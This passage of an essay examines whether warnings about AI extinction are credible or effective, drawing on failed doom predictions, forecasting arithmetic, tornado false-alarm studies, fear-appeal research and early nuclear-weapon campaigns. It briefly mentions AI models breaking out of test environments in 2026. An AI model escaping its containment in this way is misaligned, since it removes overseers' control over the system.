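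### Mueller's list

Specialists have also been wrong about the end of civilisation, and more badly than Guo's examples suggest. Ten days after Coxon's post, the political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, collected some of their predictions:

- After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.
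- After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and that nobody could evade it.
- Joseph Grew, an American ambassador whom Mueller considers normally sensible, thought a future war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in the world.
- The historian Arnold Toynbee said that wars had been growing in intensity and that the war of 1939–45 was not the climax.
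- In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most prominent scholars of international relations, declared that a third world war, fought with nuclear weapons, was coming "ineluctably" and that nobody could stop it.
- The 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* said that humanity would soon have to choose between a "final coma" and ridding the world of nuclear weapons.

The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller says the alarmists then moved on to the rise of Japan, then China, then terrorism, and finally AI. He thinks they have become more "cagey" since Morgenthau, who lost credibility over the years because he had been so certain. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say, if humanity survives to 2036, that he was "90 percent right".

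Mueller's list is evidence that eminent people can be far too sure of a coming catastrophe. The usual objection, which applies to Lewis's list of failed panics, is that survivors can only ever list predictions that failed. It doesn't apply to most of Mueller's examples, because they concern wars that would have left plenty of survivors. If Morgenthau had been right, historians in a country like New Zealand would probably be citing him today.

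Mueller's examples are weaker evidence about how often such people are wrong, because he chose only predictions that failed. Others who warned in the 1930s of a second great war were right, and epidemiologists warned of pandemics for decades before covid-19. The prime minister's prediction was not absurd, considering what the next war did to Europe. *The Fate of the Earth*, as Mueller quotes it, presents a choice, so the absence of a nuclear war doesn't refute it as it does Morgenthau.

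Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial which argued that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". This fits poorly with the rest of his case, because before a society decides to restrain an invention, somebody has to persuade it that the invention is dangerous.

### How much a quiet decade counts

Mueller's joke about being 90% right contains a serious point, which is that a decade without extinction is only weak evidence against someone who gave extinction a 10% chance. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years, roughly as Hubinger did, and a sceptic gives 0.1%. If the decade passes without extinction, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 90% and the sceptic had given it 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.90, and the odds in favour of the first forecast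 should be multiplied by that amount. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible should now give about 47% to the first and 53% to the sceptic's.

A forecaster as certain as Morgenthau loses much more credibility when nothing happens. If he gives a 99% chance of catastrophe within a decade, a quiet decade multiplies the odds that he is right, rather than the sceptic, by about 0.01, which leaves little reason to trust his forecasts. This is why the failed predictions on Mueller's list do so much damage to the credibility of the people who made them and so little to Hubinger's.

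Mueller is right that someone who forecasts a 10% chance risks almost nothing. But the sceptic gains almost nothing either, and anyone who says in 2036 that a decade without catastrophe proved AI safe will be making the same kind of mistake. It would take 29 independent forecasts of 10%, with none of the predicted events happening, to put the odds at twenty to one in the sceptic's favour. Even this arguably overstates what survivors can learn about extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe it. Yet if that argument held completely, no period of survival, however long, would count as evidence of safety, which is hard to accept.

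*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), a short fable on a forum for effective altruists, illustrates the same arithmetic. The boy says on three days that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find none, decide that he is an alarmist, stay in bed on the third day and get eaten. A commenter made the good objection that a boy who states a 5% chance every evening is giving information, while one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5% is like an oversensitive car alarm, which people sensibly ignore. Hubinger gives a number, as the first boy does, but a headline that omits it makes his warning sound like the second boy's.

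### When a warning is worth giving

Forecasters' standard rule is to warn of a danger when its probability exceeds the cost of responding divided by the loss that responding would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to the fable. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, for a total of $60, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, for a total of $600. The boy should therefore call out whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. Nearly nine in ten of his calls could then be false alarms and the village would still come out ahead, but in the fable the villagers gave up on him after two or three.

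That calculation assumes that everybody keeps responding. Roulston and Smith built a second model in which people respond less as the boy lowers his threshold and raises more false alarms. In the simplest version, when responding is a very small burden compared with the loss from an attack, he does best by waiting until the chance of a wolf reaches about 58%. This is close to the 60% at which Britain's weather service then issued early warnings of severe weather. The 58% depends entirely on how quickly the villagers lose patience, which Roulston and Smith had to assume because nobody had measured it.

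The results for rare dangers are more useful for thinking about AI. When confident forecasts are very rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms, forecasters gain less than 5% by raising the threshold for a warning. They annoy people less, but they almost never get the near-certain forecast they are waiting for. Researchers who hold back until they are sure about extinction from AI could be in the same position.

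A similar rule can include both the limits of a warning and the trust it may cost. The rule below and its numbers are the author's own illustration. A warning pays when

p × h × L > C + (1 − p) × K

- p is the probability of the danger.
- h is the share of the expected harm that people avert if they heed the warning.
- L is the loss if the danger arrives.
- C is the cost of acting on the warning.
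- K is the later loss from reduced trust if the warning proves to be a false alarm.

Suppose L is 1,000 units, C is 5 and h is 0.2, so that heeding the warning removes a fifth of the expected harm. At a probability of 10%, the left side is 0.10 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20. The warning is then worth giving if 0.9 × K is less than 15, which means the loss of trust, K, must be less than about 16.7. At a probability of 1%, the left side is only 2. This is less than C, so the warning is not worth giving even if a false alarm loses no trust.

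The table gives the lowest probability at which a warning pays, with L and C unchanged.

| Share of harm averted (h) | No trust lost (K = 0) | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 7.1% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 6.5% |

People who argue about warnings usually argue about how likely the danger is (p), but whether the warning will help (h) matters just as much. A warning that leads to nothing useful is hard to justify even when the danger is quite likely. Forlini's complaint that Coxon's post named no project to halt and no law to pass is a complaint about h.

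The rule has an obvious weakness when the loss is extinction. Someone who sets L at a million instead of 1,000 can justify a warning about a danger with a one-in-ten-thousand probability. But C might also be enormous, because a serious response to AI could mean giving up medicines and wealth. K should grow with L too, because a false alarm destroys trust that people would need for later warnings, including warnings about equally terrible things.

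We can be more precise about K if we assume it consists only of the value lost when people ignore later warnings. A later warning just like the first would be worth 20 − 5, or 15 units, if everybody heeded it. So even a false alarm that destroyed all response to one such warning would lose only 15 units, and the original would still have been worth giving. If ten such warnings lay ahead, a false alarm could reduce the response to each by only about 11% before the original was no longer worth giving. Whether to give the original warning therefore depends on how much trust a false alarm destroys.

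### Why a danger averted looks like a false alarm

Suppose 100 worlds each face a 10% chance of extinction, and each heeds a warning that cuts the risk by a fifth. On average, 90 worlds would have survived without the warning, 2 survive because of it, and 8 go extinct anyway. Historians in all 92 surviving worlds could write that experts predicted a disaster and nothing happened. Historians in the 2 worlds saved by the warning would be badly wrong to treat it as a false alarm, and they might have no way to find out.

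The millennium bug shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a warning that worked, even when the danger is much smaller. Much old software stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers expected it to fail when 1999 became 2000. They spent years repairing it, at a cost of billions to governments and companies, and very little broke. Many people concluded that it had been a panic. Defenders of the effort say the repairs prevented failures. Critics point out that Italy, South Korea and Russia did much less and also had few problems, though those countries may have benefited from software fixed elsewhere.

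Historians can at least debate this, because some countries prepared more than others. With extinction from AI, there would be no unprepared planet to compare. The people who gave the warning would lose trust whether they had been wrong about the danger or had helped avert it, so K in the rule above applies to averted dangers as well. In the 10% example, this lowers the tolerable loss of trust only slightly, from 16.7 to 16.3.

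### What tornado warnings did to trust

The best evidence on the size of the cry-wolf effect comes from American weather warnings, because the National Weather Service issues thousands of them and records what followed. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio. It varies by place, so researchers can compare places where it is higher with places where it is lower.

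Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They also estimated that a fall in the national share over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

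These are large effects on deaths rather than opinions. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe how people responded to the warnings. They inferred that people in areas with many false alarms had been slower to take shelter, and something else about those areas could have contributed to the deaths.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). They called within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, nearly all tornadoes or tornado warnings, and asked people what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to act. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering as opposed to doing nothing.

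These people did not seem to know that their warnings were unreliable. Asked how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, almost two-thirds answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. People's estimates did not predict whether they acted, but the actual ratio did. People may pick up habits from experience without keeping count, or the places with many false alarms may have differed in some unmeasured way. Trainor and colleagues urged caution themselves, and only 11% of the people they tried to reach completed the interview.

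Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the real figure was close to 88%. The real false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Those who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, slightly more likely to say they had acted.

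When Lim and colleagues asked people how they would react after a false tornado alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them. Many evidently expected to do both. Relief and gratitude rose most when no tornado arrived, and anger hardly changed.

This is weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect than the size of the sample suggests. What people say they would do after a false alarm may differ from what they do when the next siren sounds. And about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. So many counties were at or near the maximum false alarm rate that Lim and colleagues had little variation in which to find an effect. They do show that people can think highly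 of a warning system that is usually wrong.

This evidence suggests that many false alarms make people somewhat less likely to act on warnings, which can lead to deaths. It also suggests that people still respond surprisingly often, as residents of Alabama did, unlike the villagers in the fable.

### Why fewer false alarms can be worse

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are more confident, but then they miss more tornadoes. American forecasters did this in the 2010s. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, in the Christian Science Monitor, reported that the share of false alarms fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes with warnings fell from 75% to 58%. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms was still worthwhile. But his earlier study with Sutter had found that the effects of false alarms and of advance notice were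 about equal, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Forecasters also lose trust when they miss a danger. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those who received forecasts prone to false alarms protected themselves less, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons protected themselves more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season. An expert who wrongly reassures the public about AI could lose credibility in the same way.

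*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested a different solution, telling people the probability. In the experiment, 354 psychology students played the manager of a road company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), salting cost $1,000 and leaving a road unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer, and the experiment varied how readily it recommended salting.

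Students whose computer gave false alarms 68% of the time followed its advice on salting roads less, and made worse decisions, than students whose computer gave them 64% of the time. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first clear cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, and described its size as moderate. But the more cautious computer also gave worse advice, because it recommended salting when the probability of frost was as low as 10%, and students were right to ignore it on those nights. Lowering the rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved students' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

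People who warn about AI might take this as a reason to say "10%" rather than just "AI could kill us all", but people can take a low number as a reason to do nothing. In an earlier version of the same game, when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who did not, although salting was worth the money at those odds. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, likewise note that in earlier studies people who received probabilities made better decisions, but not the best possible ones.

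### A danger that can happen only once

Residents of Oklahoma hear many tornado warnings, and the tornadoes that follow some of them remind people why they have sirens. A correct warning of extinction from AI could never build trust this way, because nobody would survive to see that it was right. The people who give the warning can earn trust only from lesser events that they also predicted, such as the break-outs of summer 2026. For the same reason, nobody can check whether extinction follows a tenth of the forecasts that give it a 10% chance, as meteorologists can with rain.

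Tornado warnings also expire in less than an hour, after which people can check whether there was a tornado. Warnings about AI usually have no date at which they become false, so an impatient listener can decide after a year that they have failed, while a committed believer can keep waiting indefinitely. At least one advocate has accepted a deadline, writing in early 2025 that it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years.

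The required response also differs. A family can shelter in a bathroom for half an hour with almost no trouble, and they benefit even if the neighbours stay on the porch. Nobody can shelter from a superintelligence, so listeners can only support laws and treaties, which are slow and expensive. The evidence about sheltering doesn't show whether false alarms would make people less willing to support them.

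False alarms about rarer disasters are somewhat closer to the case of AI. On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a text alert of an incoming ballistic missile, which a second alert cancelled 38 minutes later. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. In July 2020, sirens in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State, wrongly signalled that the dam had failed, and the roads filled with people trying to escape. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real.

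Nobody in Hawaii or Carnation had lived through the disaster they were warned about, so they are more like an audience for warnings about AI than people in tornado country are. One terrifying false alarm had mixed effects in Hawaii, while repeated false alarms in Carnation seem to have stopped people from going to the evacuation site. Mackie (2023) also distinguishes between single and repeated false alarms in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre. She adds that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as well as they did before. But technical faults caused the alarms in Carnation, and a broken siren is easier to explain than a mistaken judgement about the future of AI.

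The explanation matters because people judge motives as well as accuracy. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of people described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen. Another 35% described an unjustified warning, and a few of them said the forecasters had lied. People can more easily become suspicious of warnings about AI, because some of those giving them work for companies that sell it.

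AI safety researchers may already be too afraid of this reaction. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risk, argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if a disaster is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth accepting to prevent it. That figure holds only if people respond to the last warning as they did to the first, and in Carnation they did not after eight false alarms. Grace thinks people who see real dangers keep quiet because everyone assumes a person gets only one chance to raise the alarm. She accepts that alarmists should not escape all accountability by pointing to the low odds they gave. She wants others to score them on long records of predictions, which for AI would mean forecasts about events people would survive, such as when a model will first carry out a cyberattack unaided, or how many jobs will disappear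 by a given year.

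## When fear leads to action and when it leads to paralysis

A warning can fail even when people believe it. Someone who accepts that AI might kill everyone may feel so helpless that they stop thinking about it, which is roughly what Forlini feared from Coxon's post. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. A fear appeal is their term for a message that tries to persuade by describing a danger the audience faces. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to fear appeals, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. Some people stopped paying attention, some turned on the speaker, and some forgot the message or played down the danger.

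### The extended parallel process model

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, offered an explanation of why fear moves some people to act and others to look away. Her theory, the extended parallel process model, has three steps:

1. A person who hears a warning judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems minor or remote, they lose interest and never think about remedies.
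2. If the threat seems serious, they become frightened and judge efficacy, which is the belief that a remedy works and that one is able to carry it out or help bring it about. Psychologists call the belief that the remedy works response efficacy, and the belief that one can carry it out self-efficacy.
3. If efficacy is high, they act on the danger. If it is low, they act on their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

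Suppose two smokers see a picture of a diseased lung. One thinks she could quit, so she rings a clinic. The other has failed to quit five times, so he tells himself that doctors exaggerate. A more gruesome picture might make her ring sooner, but it would only give him more fear to get rid of. If the model is right, comparing AI to nuclear war could likewise strengthen whichever reaction people were already inclined to have.

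Surveys can't easily show whether frightened people avoid thinking about a threat. Most of the Americans Rethink Priorities surveyed in June 2023 said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Some may never have felt threatened, while others may have felt threatened and pushed the thought away. Both groups would give the same answer, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

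### Two reviews that seem to disagree

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. It included experiments that compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message or none. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. This means that a randomly chosen person who got the frightening message had about a 58% chance of being closer to its recommendation than a randomly chosen person who did not. The paper found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

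Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a much more cautious conclusion from only six studies. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and tested all four combinations of high and low threat and efficacy. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31, and raising efficacy worked only when threat was high, with an effect of 0.71. They advised campaigners to use threats only if a pilot study had shown that the campaign raised efficacy.

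The reviews differ partly because they measured success differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score, and people change their minds more readily than their habits. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed behaviour separately and reported results consistent with their overall finding.

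The reviews also tested efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that did not. But they mostly compared different studies, which could have differed in other ways too. Peters and colleagues chose experiments that isolated the effect of efficacy, which left them with very few.

The two reviews agree that fear works better when people believe in a remedy. Without that belief, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a smaller benefit, while Peters and colleagues found none. One likely reason for the difference is that Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded what the message said about efficacy, not what the audience believed. Most smokers already know that quitting would help and that other people have managed it, so a warning that mentions no remedy can still reach people who are fairly confident in one.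 Few people who hear a warning about superintelligence have any idea what would stop it. The figure of 0.21 therefore probably overstates the benefit of a warning about AI that mentions no remedy.

An average can also hide studies in which fear backfired. In one experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, researchers tried to get people with bulimia to seek help. Frightening people made them much more likely to seek it when the message said that asking would be easy (an effect of 1.40), but less likely when it said that asking would be hard (−0.60). This is what Witte's model predicts, but each figure comes from only 22 people. An experiment on exercise found nearly the reverse. Fear had a large effect on women who read nothing about efficacy, and almost none on those who read only that they were capable of exercising. Some people probably respond to a frightening message by doing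 less, but this doesn't seem to be usual.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

A campaigner who can add one sentence to a warning could say that the remedy works or that the reader can help. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) tried to separate the effects of these two messages, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals that said the remedy worked had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it worked. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference, with effects of 0.29 for appeals that said this and 0.31 for those that didn't mention it.

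This is good evidence that it helps to explain why a remedy works, but weak evidence that self-efficacy doesn't matter. Only one of the 84 manuscripts in the review varied self-efficacy on its own. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, an earlier review of six meta-analyses, concluded that information about coping matters most when it raises self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín drew heavily on the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues had used, and Albarracín worked on both reviews, so the two reviews don't independently confirm that fear appeals work.

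Naming an action may not be enough to make a frightening message work. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2014) interviewed 33 people in the Netherlands who design, fund or study health campaigns. Many of them thought a frightening campaign would be fine as long as it mentioned what people should do. One advertising professional approved of pictures of blackened lungs because a smoker "can do something about it by quitting". Peters and colleagues think this greatly underestimates what it takes to convince people that they can change. By their standard, a post about extinction that ends with "contact your representative" names an action but gives readers no reason to believe in it. Albarracín is more favourable to fear appeals, but she too advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015).

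More fear doesn't seem to make up for a missing remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found a difference close to zero (−0.05, with a plausible range of −0.34 to 0.24), so the highly frightening messages might have been somewhat more or somewhat less persuasive. Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer studies that follow the same person at different levels of fear and find that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls. People who already find "AI could kill everyone" frightening may therefore be no more persuaded when they hear that it is as dangerous as nuclear war.

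### Most of the evidence is about personal health

About four-fifths of the samples in both large reviews concern health, so the reviews are much better evidence of how fear affects the way people protect themselves than of how it affects what they do as citizens. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else gets one, but someone who writes to a politician about AI gains nothing unless many others write too and the government then acts.

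Both reviews do contain a few studies on environmental and social problems, which are closer to the case of AI because one person can rarely solve them. The table compares average effects for some of the topics the reviews cover.

| Topic | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Smoking | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Cancer | 0.16 | 0.55 |
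| Driving | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Dental hygiene | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Environment and society | 0.24 | 0.06 |

An effect of 0.06 for the environment would be discouraging for anyone who wants to frighten people into supporting a treaty, but 0.24 is close to the overall average. The figures for cancer differ even more. The reviews used partly different sets of studies, only one counted attitudes, and they calculated their averages differently. With just 13 samples in one review and 11 in the other, the figures for the environment are too uncertain to settle whether fear works for shared dangers.

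### Three reasons why talk of extinction might fail

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues use other ideas from psychology to argue that people resist messages about extinction from AI for three reasons.

One reason fear may lead to paralysis is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing whatever reminded them. On this view, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but most will then reject it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who work on AI safety are unusually able to face such messages, and so misjudge how others will react.

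People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's ability at some task doubles every six months. After a year it has grown fourfold, and someone who expects the same increase every year will predict 16 times the original ability after five years, when the correct figure is 1,024 times. Highly educated people make this mistake too, even when they know about it. Warnings about recursive self-improvement depend on this kind of growth, so their timetable can sound absurd.

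People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and many people know the idea only from films such as *The Terminator*. A parent can much more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

All three tendencies are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence. Their own message test, in which extinction did worst, shows what respondents found compelling but not why. They also point out that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 Statement, but people might have ignored the subject out of fear, boredom or disbelief.

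Other research has tested the claim about death more than the other claims, and it has the least support. The message mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed. They tested several predictions from terror management theory about when mentioning death should help or hurt, and found support for none of them. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that used the word "death" had a smaller effect than messages that did not (0.16 compared with 0.34). This partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues, but the messages may have differed in other ways, and the effect was still positive. However, people in an experiment have to read the message, whereas people at home can scroll past it. The huge audience for Coxon's post is also hard to reconcile with a universal urge to look away, although viewing a post takes very little effort.

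Trippenbach and colleagues also weaken this claim with one of their own examples. They say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy because many people then remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But if people reject reminders of death, they should have rejected that film too. Whether people can picture the danger happening to them seems to matter more. The nuclear comparison might help with this, because most people have seen photographs of Hiroshima and there are none of an AI catastrophe.

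The evidence about personal connection is thin. A 1965 experiment, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The threat to the family worked well (0.84), the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and the threat to the listener backfired (−0.52). Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the result only weakly suggests that warnings should mention people's children.

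These three explanations also need different solutions. If people avoid the subject because it terrifies them, speakers should frighten them less or give them more hope. But people who misjudge exponential growth, or who can't connect the danger to themselves, are not frightened enough and need a more vivid warning. In Witte's model, they stop at the first step, before they consider whether they can do anything about the threat. The same population could include both groups, so a single message might paralyse some people and bore others.

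### What one person can do about extinction

Unlike a smoker, who can quit, a citizen cannot avert extinction alone. People can vote, sign a petition, write to a politician, or join a campaign or give money to one. Most of these are easy, so self-efficacy in the narrow sense of believing one can do them is hardly the problem. It is harder to believe that they would make a difference, because that means believing both that public pressure can move a government and that the resulting law or treaty would reduce the danger. Many of the people Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed saw AI as something that happens to them, which suggests that they start with little confidence in public pressure. Experts disagree about whether a law or treaty would reduce the danger.

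If Bigsby and Albarracín's result carries over from health to politics, campaigners should spend most of their words explaining why the remedy would work. They might also ask for a one-time action. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages recommending a one-time action, such as a vaccination, and 0.21 for those recommending a repeated one, such as exercise. Signing a petition is a one-time action, but persuading governments to negotiate a treaty and keep to it would take years of repeated effort. An easy first request may therefore bring in many people who then do nothing more.

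Here is an invented example of a bare warning:

> AI could kill everyone on Earth within ten years. It is as dangerous as nuclear war, and the companies building it do not know how to control it.

And here is one that names a remedy:

> AI could kill everyone on Earth within ten years. The most powerful systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Countries could agree to limit those chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles. Parliament votes in March on whether to open talks, and your MP is undecided. Write to her before then.

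Both messages describe the same threat. The longer one also explains why the remedy might work and when it would matter, and it requests something that takes ten minutes. In the bare warning, the nuclear comparison only makes the threat sound worse, but in the longer message it gives people a reason to think that governments can limit a dangerous technology. Witte's model predicts that fewer people would respond to the longer message with denial. The comparison could still mislead readers about how easy AI would be to control, since software is much easier to copy than a missile.

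Naming a remedy has drawbacks. Experts disagree about remedies, which is why Hendrycks left them out of the 2023 Statement. A longer message also gives the public more to disagree with, so someone who might have accepted the danger could reject the whole message because they dislike treaties. Every part of the message also has to be true, so a campaigner can't mention a vote in March if there isn't one, or promise that a treaty would work if they doubt it.

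Some people giving these warnings, such as Hubinger, admit that they do not yet have a solution. A speaker can admit this and still ask for something smaller, such as a law requiring companies to report every time a model breaks out of a test environment. People may find it easier to believe that such a law would pass and work. But it would do much less to prevent extinction than a treaty that countries kept, and a listener who has just heard that everyone might die could reasonably wonder why the speaker is asking for so little.

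## What warnings of nuclear war achieved

Scientists and campaigners have tried to frighten the public about nuclear weapons since 1945, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Trippenbach and colleagues advise against talking about extinction, yet they credit a film about nuclear war with influencing policy. Mueller treats the nuclear fears of the Cold War as one long false alarm. There is good evidence of how these warnings affected public opinion, but weaker evidence of how they affected governments.

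### The atomic scientists' campaign

While the atomic bomb was still secret, some of the scientists who built it tried to influence its use. In spring 1945 a group in Chicago urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan, or at least to first consult its allies, including the Soviet Union. All such wartime efforts failed, according to *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

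After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, but most of their audience disagreed with them. More than 80% of Americans approved of the bombing. Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* cites an October 1945 poll in which only 17% thought the new United Nations Security Council should control the making of atomic bombs.

The scientists' slogan was "no secret, no defense, world control". It meant that other countries would soon work out how to build a bomb, that nothing could protect a city from one, and that only an international authority could therefore prevent atomic war. The scientists agreed about the first two points much more than the third. Some wanted a stronger United Nations, while others wanted countries to hand over their armed forces to a world government.

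The scientists who warned of nuclear war had their clearest success in domestic law. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, they defeated the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have given soldiers a share in controlling atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Representatives from the four main bomb laboratories went to Washington and met senators three times a week. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, though Congress tightened its secrecy rules after a spy scandal.

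Fear of the bomb probably helped the scientists get those meetings. But they were also trying to defeat a particular bill, they knew far more about the subject than the senators did, and much of their case was that secrecy would damage research. This was mostly expert lobbying, so it is only weak evidence of what happens when experts frighten the public.

The campaign for international control depended much more on fear. In March 1946 the scientists published *One World or None*, a short book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others that sold about 100,000 copies. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, imagined a single bomb causing the same fires and injuries in New York. Other essays explained why defences would fail and argued for international control.

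Radio advertisements followed that summer on popular programmes such as Bob Hope's. One told listeners they were sitting on "a keg of dynamite", their own ignorance. The advertisements advised people to read the newspapers, form discussion groups and remember that their vote might matter someday. The scientists had hoped to offer a pamphlet too, but they could not raise the money. Melillo thinks the scientists naively assumed that people who understood the danger would act on it, and that disagreements among the scientists stopped them from telling people what to do. In Witte's model, people look away from frightening messages that offer no remedy, and these advertisements were close to that.

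But Melillo goes too far in suggesting that a better campaign might have prevented the arms race. International control needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which already had spies inside the American project and was working on its own bomb. American voters could at most have pushed Truman to offer better terms, and when the talks broke down, he had little reason to think the public would punish him.

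The message also gave people a reason to want more bombs, because a country with no defence could at least try to stay ahead. *How to Save the World*, David Meyer's study of antinuclear movements, says the first wave of concern lasted only a few years, until Americans feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. By 1947 David Lilienthal, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, was complaining that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would get the country nowhere, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012).

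### How Americans stopped worrying about the bomb

Fear returned in the 1950s with the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance produced by the tests, was appearing in American wheat and milk. Campaigners could now point to a harm that had already reached people's food, and governments could act on it at once by stopping the tests. One advertisement, captioned "Dr. Spock is worried", showed the childcare expert Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl.

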